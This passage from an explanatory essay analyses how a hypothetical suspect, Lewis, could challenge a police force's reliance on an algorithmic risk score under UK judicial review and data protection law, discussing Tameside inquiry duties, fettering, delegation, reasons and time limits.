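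In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the *Tameside* duty should require the authority to make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. A year earlier, Lord Sales suggested that a *Tameside*-style duty could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Bridges* already requires such an examination under the equality duty.

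For Lewis, the right question is whether the programme would suit him. His force would need to know what the score predicts, how often it is wrong and whether anyone has tested it for this purpose. A sergeant cannot find this out at night with prisoners waiting, but the force could do so once, before adopting the tool, and give its officers the results.

The main obstacle is *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), in which distant relatives of Richard III challenged the arrangements for reburying him. The High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A judge will not intervene just because another inquiry would have been sensible, but only if the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational.

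Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough. According to Huq, Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the ordinary standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it becomes not to know whether the system works. He also cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that an authority with wide discretion particularly needs the relevant information. Police have wide discretion over whom to divert from prosecution.

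If Lewis's force had bought a secret score, never tested it and let it determine who got a place, the force should lose on either view. The disagreement matters more if the force had relied on another force's tests from five years ago. A judge who followed *Plantagenet Alliance* might well accept that, and a judge who followed Craig might not. Huq's argument is easier for a court to adopt because it keeps the existing threshold, but for the same reason it will help people challenge only serious failures.

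The duty to inquire also has a gap, because an authority can meet it by finding out that its tool is poor. In Durham's own tests, about one in three high ratings was correct. A force with those figures would have met the duty, so Lewis would have to argue that no reasonable force could give so much weight to such a rating.

### Rigid policies, relevant facts and reasons

An official who has discretion must use it. The courts allow an authority to have a policy, but the authority "fetters" its discretion if it applies the policy so rigidly that it will not listen to anyone with something new to say. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* points out that courts have sometimes allowed officials to apply a policy almost automatically, but at other times have wanted the policy to play a much smaller part. A rule that nobody above a certain score may join the programme,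 with no exceptions, would be clearly open to challenge on this ground.

Lord Sales thinks officials can lawfully use automated advice if they meet conditions very close to the ICO's criteria for human review. The consequences of failing each test are different, though. Under Part 3, Allen's ten-second signature only means that Lewis should have had safeguards, while in public law it could make the refusal itself unlawful.

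The rules on relevant considerations support a similar challenge. If Allen looked only at the score, he ignored matters that he arguably had to weigh, such as the victim's wishes. A score can also be an irrelevant consideration if officers use it for a decision it was not designed to support. For example, a force could be criticised for using a two-year forecast to decide whether Lewis would turn up at court next month. Lord Sales thinks judges should ask whether the official considered how the tool performs in live use and the relevant factors outside the algorithm.

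Butler is less hopeful about what the courts will do when an official has the last word. He examines the rule against delegation, which says that a person given a power by Parliament must not hand it to someone else. In *Lavender* (1970), a planning minister broke this rule by refusing to allow mineral working on certain land unless the agriculture minister agreed. But judges look mainly at who made the final decision and tolerate a great deal of influence on it. In *New College London*, colleges issued confirmations that foreign students needed for their visas. The Supreme Court did not regard this as delegation, because immigration officials could still refuse a student and had refused a significant number.

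Butler fears that courts will treat algorithmic recommendations in the same way, as strong evidence that an official remains free to reject. The reasoning in *New College London* does give Lewis a possible argument. The court relied on the fact that officials refused people in practice, so a force whose officers almost never depart from a high score could make the same point only less convincingly. But this argument would not address the choices that worry Butler most, such as where to put the cut-off and which mistakes to avoid. He wants senior, accountable officials to make those choices themselves, and he doubts that judges will develop the law far enough to require it.

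Reasons would help Lewis discover any of these errors, but public bodies have no general duty to give them. A statute or fairness can require reasons, though it is uncertain whether fairness does so when a person is refused a place on a voluntary programme. If the force does give reasons, it cannot easily improve them later. Courts are suspicious of explanations that appear only after a challenge, especially without notes from the time, such as two pages of careful reasoning in a witness statement when the custody record contains only "High risk".

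### Lewis's two claims

| | Data protection claim | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| What Lewis must show | A breach of Part 3, such as missing safeguards or wrong data | A public law error, such as a rigid policy or an irrational failure to inquire |
| Is it essential that no human was meaningfully involved? | Yes for section 50C, no for wrong data | No |
| Time limit | Generally six years | Promptly, and within three months unless the court extends it |
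| Main source of evidence | Access request, then disclosure in the claim | The force's duty of candour |
| Likely result if he wins | Safeguards, corrected data, perhaps compensation | The force must decide again |

If the force takes the full three months to answer Lewis's access request, the whole period for seeking judicial review could pass before he gets an answer. He should therefore write to the force at once, setting out his proposed claim and asking for the score, the policy, the custody record and any test results. Under the duty of candour, a public authority must explain the relevant facts to the court, including those that harm its case. It is debatable whether the duty applies before a claim begins. Lord Sales thinks it should when the challenge is to an automated system, and that judges should be more willing to extend the time limit in such cases.

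If the force's reply shows that Allen signed within a minute under a policy that allowed no exceptions, Lewis has a good argument on both routes. Judicial review is the better one because it challenges the refusal directly. If the reply contains Brown's detailed notes, the section 50C claim will probably fail. Lewis could still argue that the force gave Brown an untested score, but Brown's independent reasons make the score less important and the *Tameside* argument weaker. By law, the court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same anyway.

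The criminal case also makes judicial review difficult. Judges rarely review decisions to prosecute, partly because defendants can raise most complaints at trial, and they are most willing to intervene when the police or prosecutors ignored their own settled policy. A judicial review can also take months, by which time a magistrates' court may have convicted him. His solicitor may get a quicker result by showing the prosecutor the wrong conviction or the ten-second signature, because prosecutors must keep their cases under review and can still decide that a charge is not in the public interest.

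Challenging the whole tool would be harder still. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the Supreme Court warned judges against using statistical exercises to decide whether a policy creates too great a risk of unfairness. Experts on algorithms are expensive, and the supplier may insist on secrecy. The law firm Sharpe Pritchard quotes the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, as saying that judicial review is "not well-suited" to examining automated decisions. Lord Sales proposes that where there are signs of a systemic fault, the authority should have to explain how its system works, because it has the information. Judges could adopt this proposal without new legislation, and it would help people like Lewis more than any of their current rights to ask questions.
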